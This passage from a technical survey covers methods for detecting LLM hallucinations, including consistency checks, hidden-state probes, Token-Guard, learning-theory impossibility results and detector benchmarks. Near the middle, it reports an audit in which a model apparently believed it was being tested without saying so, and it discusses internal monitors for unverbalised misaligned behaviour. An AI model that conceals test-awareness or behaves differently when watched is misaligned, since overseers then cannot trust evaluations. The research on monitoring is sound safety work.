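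Part of this gap follows from the definition, since self-consistent errors are the ones a consistency check must miss. Detectors of other kinds also did worse, which is more informative. For Llama3.1-8B on science questions, the score of a detector based on the probability of the answer fell from 0.82 to 0.63. Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

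This limits what SHARS can achieve. Suppose that 52 of 100 draft claims are true, 36 are errors that vary between samples, and 12 are errors that the model always repeats. Even a consistency check that removed all 36 and rejected no true claims would leave 12 false claims among 64, or 19%. The program would treat those 12 as verified, and later sentences could build on them.

Written-out reasoning may make the problem worse. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights the same. In all ten comparisons, turning reasoning on raised the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. For Qwen3-32B, the model in the SHARS experiment, the probability rose from 0.297 to 0.487 on one set of mathematics problems.

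Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so there were fewer errors to detect, though agreement became less reliable for detecting them. Althoubi tested mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and the effect on biographies could differ.

A second model offers some protection because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the internal values of both the answering model and a second model. This raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on science questions. Li and colleagues designed SHARS to accept any detector, so a developer could use a second model or a web search instead of checking the model's own consistency.

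### Training the model to leave out doubtful claims

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) moves the checking from generation into training. In its method, calibration-aware generation, a model reasons as usual but labels how reliable each step is, then bases its answer on the steps it labelled reliable.

To create the training examples, the researchers had a model reason about a question and answer it. A program split each reasoning step into claims, searched the web for evidence and calculated the share that the evidence supported. In the simplest version, a step counted as "reliable" if that share reached a threshold. GPT-5 then revised the answer, removing or toning down whatever came from unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this raised the average share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the revised answers contained nothing that wasn't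 in the original reasoning or answer.

The model learns to produce the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer in one pass. Smaller models can go through a further stage in which a stronger model guides their output token by token. The table below shows results on biographies without that stage. The reinforcement learning method rewards factual answers directly, and the abstention method teaches a model to decline when it is likely to be wrong.

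| Model | Original | Abstention | Reinforcement learning | Calibration-aware generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.3 | 23.4 | 32.0 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.9 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.5 | 32.2 | 47.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2 | 33.9 | 55.0 | 61.1 |

These scores are not precision and can't be set beside those for SHARS. They combine precision P with a measure R of how many supported claims the answer contains, relative to an expected number K:

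score = 2PR / (P + R), where R = min(supported claims / K, 1).

If K is 20, an answer with 12 supported claims out of 16 has P = 0.75 and R = 0.60, and scores 0.67. A shorter answer with eight claims, all supported, scores 0.57. A refusal scores 0 no matter how little the model knows, so the low results for abstention partly reflect the choice of measure.

VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores, which may favour the new method. It also provided the reward for the reinforcement learning in the table, which therefore had the same advantage but gained less.

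SHARS leaves the model's weights unchanged but needs extra computation to check every answer. Calibration-aware generation requires retraining, but afterwards it cut decoding time by up to 37% because the answers left out doubtful material. Its labels come from outside evidence, so in principle a model could learn to mark a claim as unreliable even if it would repeat that claim in every sample. However, the model can still mark a false step as reliable, and no program stops it from using a step that it has marked as unreliable.

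A developer could also combine training with filtering. According to Paper Notes, applying SHARS to a model trained with FactAlign, an earlier method that rewards factual sentences, raised precision from 53.1% to 80.6%.

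## Probes inside the model that flag false names as they appear

Most of the extra computation in SHARS probably comes from asking the model about its own claims. A probe avoids these questions by looking for signs of a false statement in numbers the model already computed while writing.

### What a probe reads

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called the hidden state. In the models that *Grounding Probes* (2026) examines, the list ranges from 2,048 numbers in a 3-billion-parameter model to 5,120 in a 14-billion-parameter model.

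As in Anthropic's two-stage safety filter, a linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers. It then turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here h is the hidden state, w the list of weights and b a constant. If h were just (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), w were (1.0, 0.5, 1.2) and b were −1, the total would be 1.4 and the probability 0.80. This probe can recover only information the model already stores in a simple, additive form.

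For the 14-billion-parameter model, running the probe takes about 10,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the model takes roughly 28 billion. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), probes took between 1.3 and 6.7 milliseconds, and generating the answer took 4.33 seconds. Detection takes longer if the probe reads a separate "observer" model instead of the one writing the text, as in *Grounding Probes*, because running the observer takes far longer than running the probe.

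### Labelling names with web search

A probe that detects falsehoods is trained on examples of true and false text. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues labelled entities such as names, dates, quantities and citations. An entity occupies particular tokens in the answer, whereas a claim usually has to be restated before anyone can check it, which makes it hard to trace the error back to the tokens that caused it.

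The researchers collected more than 20,000 prompts about specialist topics, famous people, research literature and court cases, and asked for as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated, so a true but obscure detail could be marked as hallucinated. A program discarded any entity that did not appear word for word in the answer, because the labelling model sometimes made up text.

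An entity counted as hallucinated if it was made up, or if it was real but wrong in its sentence, like "Sydney" in "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Some errors have no single false entity, such as the claim that a real senator blocked a treaty he never opposed. For these, the labelling model often marked the whole phrase.

A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a second test, the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling model found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities it picked out. Every planted error it missed was in an entity it had not picked out.

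### Training on the telling token

The probe reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model and scores every token. An entity's label covers all its tokens, which is a problem when only one of them is wrong. In "born in 2002", the first three tokens may be correct and only the final "02" wrong.

Suppose the probe gives the four tokens of this phrase scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.90. The standard training penalty for a token labelled false is −ln p, where p is the token's score. The penalties for the four tokens add up to 7.0 and push the probe to raise its score for "born". If the penalty instead uses only the highest score in the phrase, it is 0.1 and the probe is already nearly right. For a true entity, the same rule requires even the highest score to be low.

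Training combines the two penalties:

loss = (1 − ω) × (weighted token penalties) + ω × (penalties on the highest score in each entity).

ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe first learns from every token and then concentrates on the most telling one. SingProbe phases in its emphasis on high-scoring tokens in a similar way. Tokens inside entities count ten times as much as others in the first penalty, which also limits the damage when the labelling model has overlooked an error.

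The researchers also trained probes together with adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. These probes detect more errors than a plain linear probe, but the adapters can change what the model writes, which a linear probe does not. With unrestricted adapters, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. When training included a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities, accuracy was 71.2% and nearly all of the improvement in detection remained.

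### Detection scores and transfer

The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. The comparison method is semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers disagree in meaning.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact: long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench: long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA: short answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
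| MATH: worked mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The first two rows may overstate the probes' advantage. The same labelling process produced the training and test labels, so a probe can score well partly by learning the labelling mistakes. The version of semantic entropy used is also weak for long text. It samples ten continuations from just before the entity, and after "She also won", those could name ten different prizes that the person really did win. The probes still lead on TriviaQA and MATH, where the labels come from known answers, but by less. TriviaQA is also easier than ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

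The lead is not universal. On MATH, semantic entropy scored slightly higher than the linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B (0.852 against 0.845).

Even an AUROC of 0.90 leaves many errors. On LongFact, the probe with adapters caught 72% of false entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of true ones. If one entity in five were false, more than a third of its alarms would be wrong.

The probes transferred well to answers written by other models. A probe's AUROC on these answers was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's answers, which suggests that it detects something more general than one model's uncertainty. Using a probe this way requires running the probe's own model over the other model's text. The MATH result shows that the probes also transfer to another kind of task, since their training labels covered only entities.

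Probes transferred less evenly between short and long answers. Those trained on long answers scored within 0.05 of specialised probes on short ones, while those trained on short answers scored about 0.10 below specialised probes on long ones. Developers therefore can't avoid the expensive labelling by training on trivia questions alone.

Asking the model directly is a poor substitute for a probe. When Obeso and colleagues asked the two Llama models whether sentences in their own long answers contained a hallucination, the AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.68.

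### Withholding doubtful answers

The researchers also used the probe as a filter on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The program stopped the model and returned "I don't know" as soon as any token scored above 0.5. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model | Questions attempted | Accuracy on attempted questions | Correct answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
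|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1% → 19.1% | 27.9% → 50.4% | 21.2 → 9.6 | 54.9 → 9.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.5% → 7.6% | 18.6% → 37.6% | 5.5 → 2.9 | 24.0 → 4.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.8% → 9.2% | 9.1% → 23.2% | 5.4 → 2.1 | 54.4 → 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1% → 2.2% | 19.7% → 48.8% | 2.0 → 1.1 | 8.1 → 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.4% → 11.2% | 5.5% → 11.3% | 4.4 → 1.3 | 75.0 → 9.9 |

For Llama-3.3-70B, the filter removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones. About half of the remaining answers were wrong. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of correct answers too high for practical use.

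Stopping at the first alarm would work worse in long answers. If the probe wrongly flags 10% of true entities and these errors are independent, only 35% of answers with ten true entities would finish without an alarm. Regenerating or deleting the flagged passage would keep more of the text.

### From an alarm to a true statement

A probe's score does not provide the right answer. For example, a probe may give "Sydney" a 90% chance of being false without identifying "Canberra" as the correct name. The program can backtrack and let the model try again, which helps if the model often gets the fact right. On SimpleQA, however, Llama-3.3-70B answered 72% of the questions it attempted incorrectly, so many second attempts would also be wrong.

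A more direct approach is to change the hidden state itself. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and a program can subtract that direction while the model writes. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) tried this with a direction that identified hallucinations with about 80% accuracy. The model still hallucinated, and its later layers rebuilt the signal within two or three steps. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) also found that probes could detect hallucinations but steering the hidden states did not reduce them. The pattern a probe detects may accompany false statements without causing them, and removing it does not add any facts to the model.

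Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained a model to act on the probes' flags instead. One probe locates each factual claim, and a second estimates whether it is false. If the second probe flags a claim, the model chooses in a separate exchange whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes grade the model's retractions and corrections, and training uses these grades as rewards. Corrections need their own probe because they must supply a true replacement as well as withdraw the claim.

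With the best of 32 attempts at each intervention, Gemma-3-12B hallucinated 58% less than before. Of this reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting the interventions into the answer as the model wrote it, which affected what it wrote next. Only 13 came from resolving the flagged claims. With the same monitoring and inserted interventions, the untrained model hallucinated about 31% less, so much of the benefit came from interrupting the model rather than teaching it to repair claims.

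### Token-Guard: hidden states without truth labels

Probes depend on expensive labels. Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, use hidden states without any. For each candidate token, the program calculates

score = 0.6 × (similarity to the earlier text) + 0.4 × P(token).

The similarity is the cosine between the candidate's hidden state and the average hidden state of the tokens accepted so far. It is 1 when the two point in the same direction. For the first token, the program uses the average hidden state of the input instead. It prunes candidates that score below 0.4.

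Suppose the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.55 and "Canberra" 0.40, and both have a similarity of 0.80. Their scores are 0.70 and 0.64, so both pass, and the false name ranks higher. Any token with a similarity above 0.67 passes, however low its probability. The score rises with a token's probability and its fit with the surrounding text, and both can be high for a plausible falsehood.

The program then groups accepted tokens into segments and scores each segment on its token scores, how smoothly the hidden states change from token to token, and its similarity to the input. It accepts segments that score at least 0.75 and discards those below 0.55. For segments that score in between, it regenerates the weakest token and its two neighbours, up to three times. It then assembles the segments into a chain of reasoning and scores the whole chain. If the chain repeatedly fails, the program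 returns "cannot answer".

Zhu and colleagues offer a proof that checking tokens reduces hallucination. The proof assumes that a token's score measures how likely it is to be false, and that the method lowers the probability of high-scoring tokens. Their program doesn't compute this likelihood, and it favors high-scoring tokens, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

The main experiments used seven sets of questions, most of which supply a passage containing the answer. F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100, and is different from the F1 used for detectors. The table gives averages over the seven sets.

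| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 28.3 | 44.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 34.6 | 45.1 |
| Guided decoding, which has the model evaluate its own steps | 34.7 | 45.8 |
| Token-Guard | 51.0 | 54.0 |

An appendix adds Self-RAG, which retrieves documents and criticises its own drafts. It averaged 51.8 with the Llama model, slightly more than Token-Guard.

Part of Token-Guard's gain comes from its prompt, which gives the model instructions for each kind of question, such as to begin with "Yes", "No" or "Maybe". On two of the question sets, average F1 fell from 56.2 to 43.9 without these instructions and to 37.3 without the token scores. The token scores therefore helped more than the instructions, but an answer can also get a higher F1 for having the expected form, and F1 does not count false statements.

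In one example, a passage reports that the American footballer Frank Gore ran 148 yards in the first half and scored on a 61-yard run. When asked how many yards he scored, two other methods answered 148, while Token-Guard correctly answered 61. Both numbers are in the passage, so a filter that only checks for unsupported numbers would have accepted either answer.

Across four of the question sets, Token-Guard took an average of 113 seconds per answer, compared with about 10 for step-by-step reasoning. On questions about COVID-19 research, it took 301 seconds. It generated about 12,100 tokens per answer, compared with 777 for step-by-step reasoning. Token-Guard and linear probes both read hidden states, but Token-Guard needs far more time and computation.

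### Do internal signals reveal false claims?

In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) conclude that "internal states" alone cannot reliably separate true from false claims in long answers. This appears to contradict the probe results, but by "internal states" they mean token probabilities and the entropy of those probabilities, and they did not include hidden states in that test.

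Researchers split answers by Llama-3-8B into claims, checked them with Google Search and selected 223 true and 223 false ones. They then tried to tell the true claims from the false by averaging token probabilities over all tokens, over the least certain tokens and over tokens in entities. None of these averages was reliably better than guessing. The researchers' explanation is that token probabilities reflect the model's confidence in a claim's wording, not in its correctness.

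The same paper supports the finding that hidden states help a trained detector. Its probe, a small neural network trained on hidden states with labels from web search, reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, where guessing scores 50%. The model reached 76.1% when fine-tuned to judge claims, and 79.6% when the training also included explanations and a question-answering task.

Labelled training explains part of the difference, but the experiments do not isolate its effect, because the successful probe also had a richer signal than the token probabilities. A fairer test would train a classifier on those probabilities with the same labels. Labels can't be the whole explanation, because prompting the model to answer "True" or "False" reached 69.9% with no further training apart from choosing a threshold.

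Unlike Qin and colleagues, Obeso and colleagues found that token probabilities carried some information on LongFact, with an AUROC of 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B. Obeso's team scored entities in the original answer, whereas Qin's team had the model restate the answer as separate claims. If Qin's team took the probabilities from the restated claims, the rewording could have hidden the signal. The two studies also used different models and labels.

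Qin and colleagues also found that their probe did worse on a kind of text it wasn't trained on. It scored 77.0% on biographies when trained on biographies, but 71.1% when trained on LongFact. The lower score is slightly below the 72.3% from prompting, so training on labels from a different kind of text brought no advantage.

### Turning internal activity into text

A linear probe detects only what it was trained to detect, but newer tools describe a hidden state in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to turn a hidden state into a description and another to rebuild the hidden state from that description. Training rewards closer reconstructions. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model appeared to believe it was being tested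 but did not say so. The training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on research that could help safety work within 18 months. As models do more of their thinking without writing it down, reading their outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. The team focuses on misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words, which is a different problem from factual error. A model that is mistaken about a fact may show no sign of doubt for such a monitor to detect.

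## Why a reliable test for truth is hard to write

Every detector of false statements depends on a definition of "false". A grammar defines exactly what code is valid, but there is no equivalent for deciding whether ordinary statements are true. The developer has to make several choices to judge even a simple sentence.

### Specifying the test for one sentence

Suppose a user asks on 10 March who runs an invented company called Halden, and the model writes "Halden's chief executive is Anna Berg, who joined from a rival in 2019."

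The developer first has to decide whether to test sentences, claims or tokens. The sentence makes at least three claims, that Berg is the chief executive, that she came from a rival and that she joined in 2019. If she actually joined in 2018, a sentence-level test rejects the whole sentence, a claim-level test rejects only the third claim, and a token-level test flags only "2019". People who label errors also disagree about how much text to mark. Huang and Lane (2026) combined six labelled datasets in *SHAM-Bench* and found that labellers marked as few words as possible in some datasets and longer passages in others. When a detector based on GPT-5-mini found a marked error, it flagged an average of 23 extra words if it flagged too much text and missed an average of 31 words if it flagged too little.

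The test also needs a date, which text in the present tense rarely states. If Berg resigned on 1 March, the sentence is false as an answer given on 10 March, but it may still be a faithful summary of an article from February.

Names can be ambiguous too. "Halden" might mean a holding company or a subsidiary with its own chief executive. The developer also has to decide whether an interim or joint chief executive counts.

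Sources may disagree. On 10 March, the company's website might still name Berg after a newspaper has reported her resignation. If the report is right, a rule that always follows the website would reject the correct answer until someone updates the page. Following the latest report instead would mean accepting a rumour when it is false.

Finally, there may be no source that mentions Berg's previous job. Rejecting all unsupported claims blocks many true statements about little-known people, but accepting unsupported claims lets invented details through. When Obeso and colleagues labelled names for their probe, they counted unsupported ones as hallucinated. The developer faces a similar choice about conclusions that a source implies but does not state, such as the growth rate that Beccard's number rule would reject.

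### Learning from true statements alone

Developers rarely write out all these rules. They usually train a detector on examples, so the choice of examples matters. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) analysed a detector trained only on true statements.

In their mathematical model, numbers can stand for statements. The true statements form a set K, which is on a known list of candidate sets. The detector receives one member of K at each step and eventually receives them all. It can also check whether a number belongs to any given candidate set, or to G, the set of everything a language model can write. After each step, it guesses whether the model hallucinates, which means that G contains something outside K. The detector succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on.

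In one example, the candidates for the set of true statements are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. Suppose only the even numbers are true. A model that writes only multiples of 4 leaves out many truths but doesn't hallucinate, while one that writes the multiples of 3 does hallucinate, because 3 is odd. The difficulty is that every even number is also a multiple of 1, so true examples can never rule out the candidate "all whole numbers", which contains every truth and infinitely many falsehoods.

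A detector can succeed in this example, although Karbasi and colleagues state that none can. It calculates the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far. After 12, 8 and 6, for instance, the divisor has gone from 12 to 4 to 2. If the truth is the multiples of i, the divisor eventually equals i, because i itself appears among the examples. This identifies K, so the detector can compare the model's output with K.

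The general theorem still holds, and other candidate sets show why. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, use evenly spaced integers, either from some starting point upwards or in both directions. With a spacing of one, the truth is either all integers from some starting point upwards or all integers without exception. Suppose the model can write any integer. An adversary can defeat every detector as follows:

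1. The adversary shows the detector 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If the examples continued this way, the truth would start at 0 and the model would hallucinate, because it can write −1. A successful detector must therefore report a hallucination at some point.
2. When it does, the adversary shows it −1 and continues with larger numbers. The truth could now start at −1, so the detector must report a hallucination again.
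3. The adversary repeats this with −2, −3 and so on.

The full sequence contains every integer, so the true set is all the integers and the model does not hallucinate. But the detector has given the wrong answer infinitely often.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible exactly when a learner could identify the true set from true examples alone. A learner that identifies the set can check the model against it, as in the example with multiples. Conversely, a learner with a working detector can test each candidate set as if it were a language model. The learner drops any candidate that lacks an observed truth, and the detector eventually flags any that contains all the truths plus some falsehoods. The learner picks the first candidate on the list that passes both tests. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that very few collections of candidates allow a learner to identify the true set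 this way.

A detector can overcome this obstacle if it also sees examples labelled false. Suppose it sees every integer in turn, labelled true or false, and reports a hallucination once it sees a number labelled false that the model can write. If the true numbers start at 0 but the model can write −1, the detector finds the error when it reaches −1. This method works for any list of candidates for the truth.

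The mathematical model is highly idealised. Every statement is true or false, all examples and labels are correct, users give no prompts, and the detector has unlimited computing time. The detector judges everything the language model can write as a whole, whereas a filter must judge individual sentences. Karbasi and colleagues argue that detection is probably even harder in practice, where some statements are neither clearly true nor clearly false. But their detector must eventually stop making mistakes, while a filter can be useful even if it makes some.

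The positive result is also limited, because its detector never has to recognise a new falsehood. The detector compares the model's output with a growing list of known falsehoods, and it succeeds only because every falsehood eventually appears on that list. The theorem is a reason to include false examples in training, as Obeso and colleagues did, but it does not show how many examples a detector needs or how well the detector will judge unfamiliar claims.

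### Why base models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) connects the difficulty of detecting errors to how often a model writes them. Its bound applies to base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to be helpful or cautious.

Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| the number of texts in each. The training distribution contains only valid texts. The model can serve as a detector if a program counts a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The test for this detector draws half its texts from the training distribution and half at random from E. The bound is

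error ≥ 2 × misclassification − |V|/|E| − δ.

- "Error" is the probability that the model writes a text in E.
- "Misclassification" is the share of test texts that the detector gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

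The proof covers both mistakes the detector can make. If the detector accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. If the detector rejects valid texts, the model gives all texts below the threshold at least as much total probability as the rejected texts have in the training distribution, minus δ. Each valid text below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, and errors account for the rest.

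Suppose a model must name the birthday of someone it knows nothing about, and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Each has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the detector rejects them all. The valid date makes up half of the test, so the detector's misclassification rate is 0.5. No date exceeds the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound on the model's error rate is therefore 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, almost exactly the true rate of 364/365.

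A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the bound. If every answer in the training distribution gives a date, this model puts all its probability on a text that has zero probability in that distribution, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. Ordinary training of a base model tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities.

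The share of birthdays that appear only once in the training data indicates how often a base model has to guess. An estimate devised by Alan Turing uses this share to approximate the probability that the next question concerns something the data never covered. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The model may have memorised the birthdays it saw once, but their number indicates how many others it never saw.

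The 20% is approximate because the full theorem subtracts further terms, which shrink as the number of training examples grows. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum would be about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million.

### What this means for filters

Kalai and colleagues emphasise that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program could avoid it by answering a fixed set of questions from a database, using a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise replying "I don't know". A filter can also use outside information and abstention.

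In the birthday example, a filter can't use the model's probabilities to find the right date because all dates score the same. If the filter rejects one date, the model draws another that is just as likely to be wrong. A register of births would solve the problem, but copying the date from it would be far quicker than redrawing until the model's date matched, which would take 365 attempts on average. Without a register, a consistency check could show that repeated answers differ but not which one is right, so the filter would have to abstain.

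A filter helps when it has information that the generator did not use, or when it is allowed to abstain. That information can come from the same model that generated the text. In the snowballing experiments, for example, GPT-4 identified most of its own false claims as false in separate sessions.

Most tests of language models discourage abstention. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one could give partial credit. A model that guesses will therefore usually outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure. They propose adding a confidence threshold t to the instructions. A correct answer would earn one point, an abstention none, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

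p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, so answering pays only above 90% confidence. A filter could use the same rule to decide when to abstain, provided that its confidence scores were reliable.

### Avoiding falsehoods without losing truths

A generator that abstains also leaves some truths unwritten. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether a generator trained only on true statements could eventually write every remaining truth and no falsehoods. They proved that for most collections of candidate sets of truths, no generator that writes one token at a time can do this. If the training data also includes falsehoods labelled as false, it is possible for every countable collection (one whose members can be put in a numbered list).

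Suppose again that the truth is either all integers or all integers from an unknown starting point upwards. A generator that always writes a number larger than any it has seen makes no mistakes, but it never writes one below the smallest it has seen. To cover those smaller numbers, it would have to risk writing one below the starting point. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for any countable collection, a generator can eventually stop making errors if it is allowed to leave truths out.

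Later work measured what share of the truths such a generator can cover. Kleinberg and Wei (2025) note in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* that no generator can guarantee more than half, because an adversary can present about half of the truths as examples before the generator writes them. Their earlier algorithm guaranteed an eighth. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) report in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that a newer algorithm reaches one half for every countable collection and makes only finitely many errors, so it eventually stops making them.

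The conflict returns if the generator has to write the most important truths early. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) rank statements by preference and count a truth only if the generator writes it before a deadline, which can be later for lower-ranked truths. Whatever the deadlines, a generator that eventually stops making errors cannot guarantee that it will write any positive share of the truths on time. The examples may suggest for a long time that only a small set of statements is true, and a cautious generator stays within that set while deadlines pass. If the deadlines grow faster than in proportion to rank, a generator that keeps making errors, but at a rate that falls towards zero, can still write half of the truths on time.

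The required error rate might not fall to zero for collections too large to put in a numbered list. Panigrahi and colleagues show that, for any rate above zero, some such collection requires at least that error rate in the long run.

These theorems concern infinite sets and unlimited time, so they do not predict the error rate of any particular system. But real filters have a similar trade-off. The stricter setting of SHARS, for example, removed more supported claims than unsupported ones.

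### Can hallucination become negligible?

Xu and colleagues (2024) used the theory of computation to argue that in some settings, any language model will hallucinate on infinitely many inputs, whatever its training. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this but reply that infinitely many inputs can still be very rare. For example, suppose a program picks the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. Infinitely many numbers are greater than 20, but their combined probability is less than one in a million.

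Enough correct training data can provably make the probability of hallucination as small as desired. The data must consist of questions drawn from the same distribution as the users' questions, each with an acceptable answer. The proof uses a program that memorises the answers and repeats them. Under such weak assumptions, any method may need enormous amounts of data in the worst case, because knowing one answer may not help predict another. An alphabet of 27 characters allows more than 200 trillion different strings of just ten characters.

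Suzuki and colleagues offer the theorem as a reply to the argument from computation, not as a practical method. It is compatible with the bound from Kalai and colleagues, because the model rarely has to guess once the data cover almost every question. The theorem does not provide a test for truth, since the memorising program never checks whether a statement is true. It also assumes that the acceptable answers never change, so it does not cover a question about a company's current chief executive.

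Neither these theorems nor Ball and colleagues' theorem about harmful text sets a minimum error rate for a detector in ordinary use, so researchers have to measure how well detectors work.

### How accurate detectors are now

Huang and Lane tested detectors on 6,461 texts in which people had marked the unsupported words. The table shows the best and worst of five detectors on each of six tasks. F1 again measures detection accuracy, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

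| Task | Best detector | F1 | Worst detector | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers based on a supplied passage | RAGTruth | 0.865 | PsiloQA | 0.072 |
| Descriptions of structured data | RAGTruth | 0.654 | PsiloQA | 0.089 |
| Summaries | LettuceDetect | 0.541 | PsiloQA | 0.359 |
| Biographies | GPT-5-mini | 0.525 | LettuceDetect | 0.198 |
| Translations | GPT-5-mini | 0.435 | PsiloQA | 0.216 |
| Answers without a supplied passage | GPT-5-mini | 0.402 | FAVA | 0.319 |

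The detectors' rankings change considerably between tasks. LettuceDetect is the best detector for summaries and the worst for biographies. PsiloQA comes last on four tasks but second on biographies, with a score of 0.363.

Much of this variation comes from the training data. The RAGTruth detector was trained on the RAGTruth dataset, which also supplied all the test examples for the first two tasks. It scored 0.835 on summaries from that dataset but only 0.357 and 0.323 on two other collections of summaries. In PsiloQA's training set, 96% of the examples contained hallucinations, and the detector trained on it flags too much in tasks where hallucinations are rare.

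GPT-5-mini received only instructions and no special training for the task, and its scores varied least, from 0.402 to 0.603. Its average was 0.498, compared with 0.518 for the RAGTruth detector. Without step-by-step reasoning, its average fell to 0.425. An F1 of 0.5 could mean that the detector finds half of the unsupported words and that half of the words it flags are supported, in which case a filter that deleted every flagged word would remove as many supported words as unsupported ones.

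Errors in the human labels may make the detectors look worse than they are. GPT-5-mini's flags overlapped with 7,542 of the 10,066 marked passages. GPT-5.4 reviewed the 2,524 that GPT-5-mini missed and attributed 64% of those misses to labelling mistakes. No expert checked that review, and the two models come from the same company, so the figure is only a rough guide.

The benchmark measures faithfulness to a reference text, not factuality. For biographies and questions without a supplied passage, GPT-5 retrieved the reference. The comparison also leaves out probes and consistency checks. Newer models than GPT-5-mini may score higher, but their scores would still depend on the reference and the quality of the labels.

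### Proof checkers

Formal mathematics has a reliable test. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the user writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks every step against fixed rules. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the system's axioms, barring a bug in the checker. The checker needs no training data and doesn't depend on sources that may conflict.

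Proof checking is possible even though no program can decide the truth of every sentence of arithmetic, because the checker only has to verify an argument that the author supplies. Finding the argument is the hard part, and that is left to the author. A language model can propose a proof, read the error messages and try again, which is rejection sampling with a predicate that almost never accepts a bad proof. If the checker rejects a proof, the theorem may still be true.

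The checker cannot tell whether the formal theorem expresses what its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns the equation

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.

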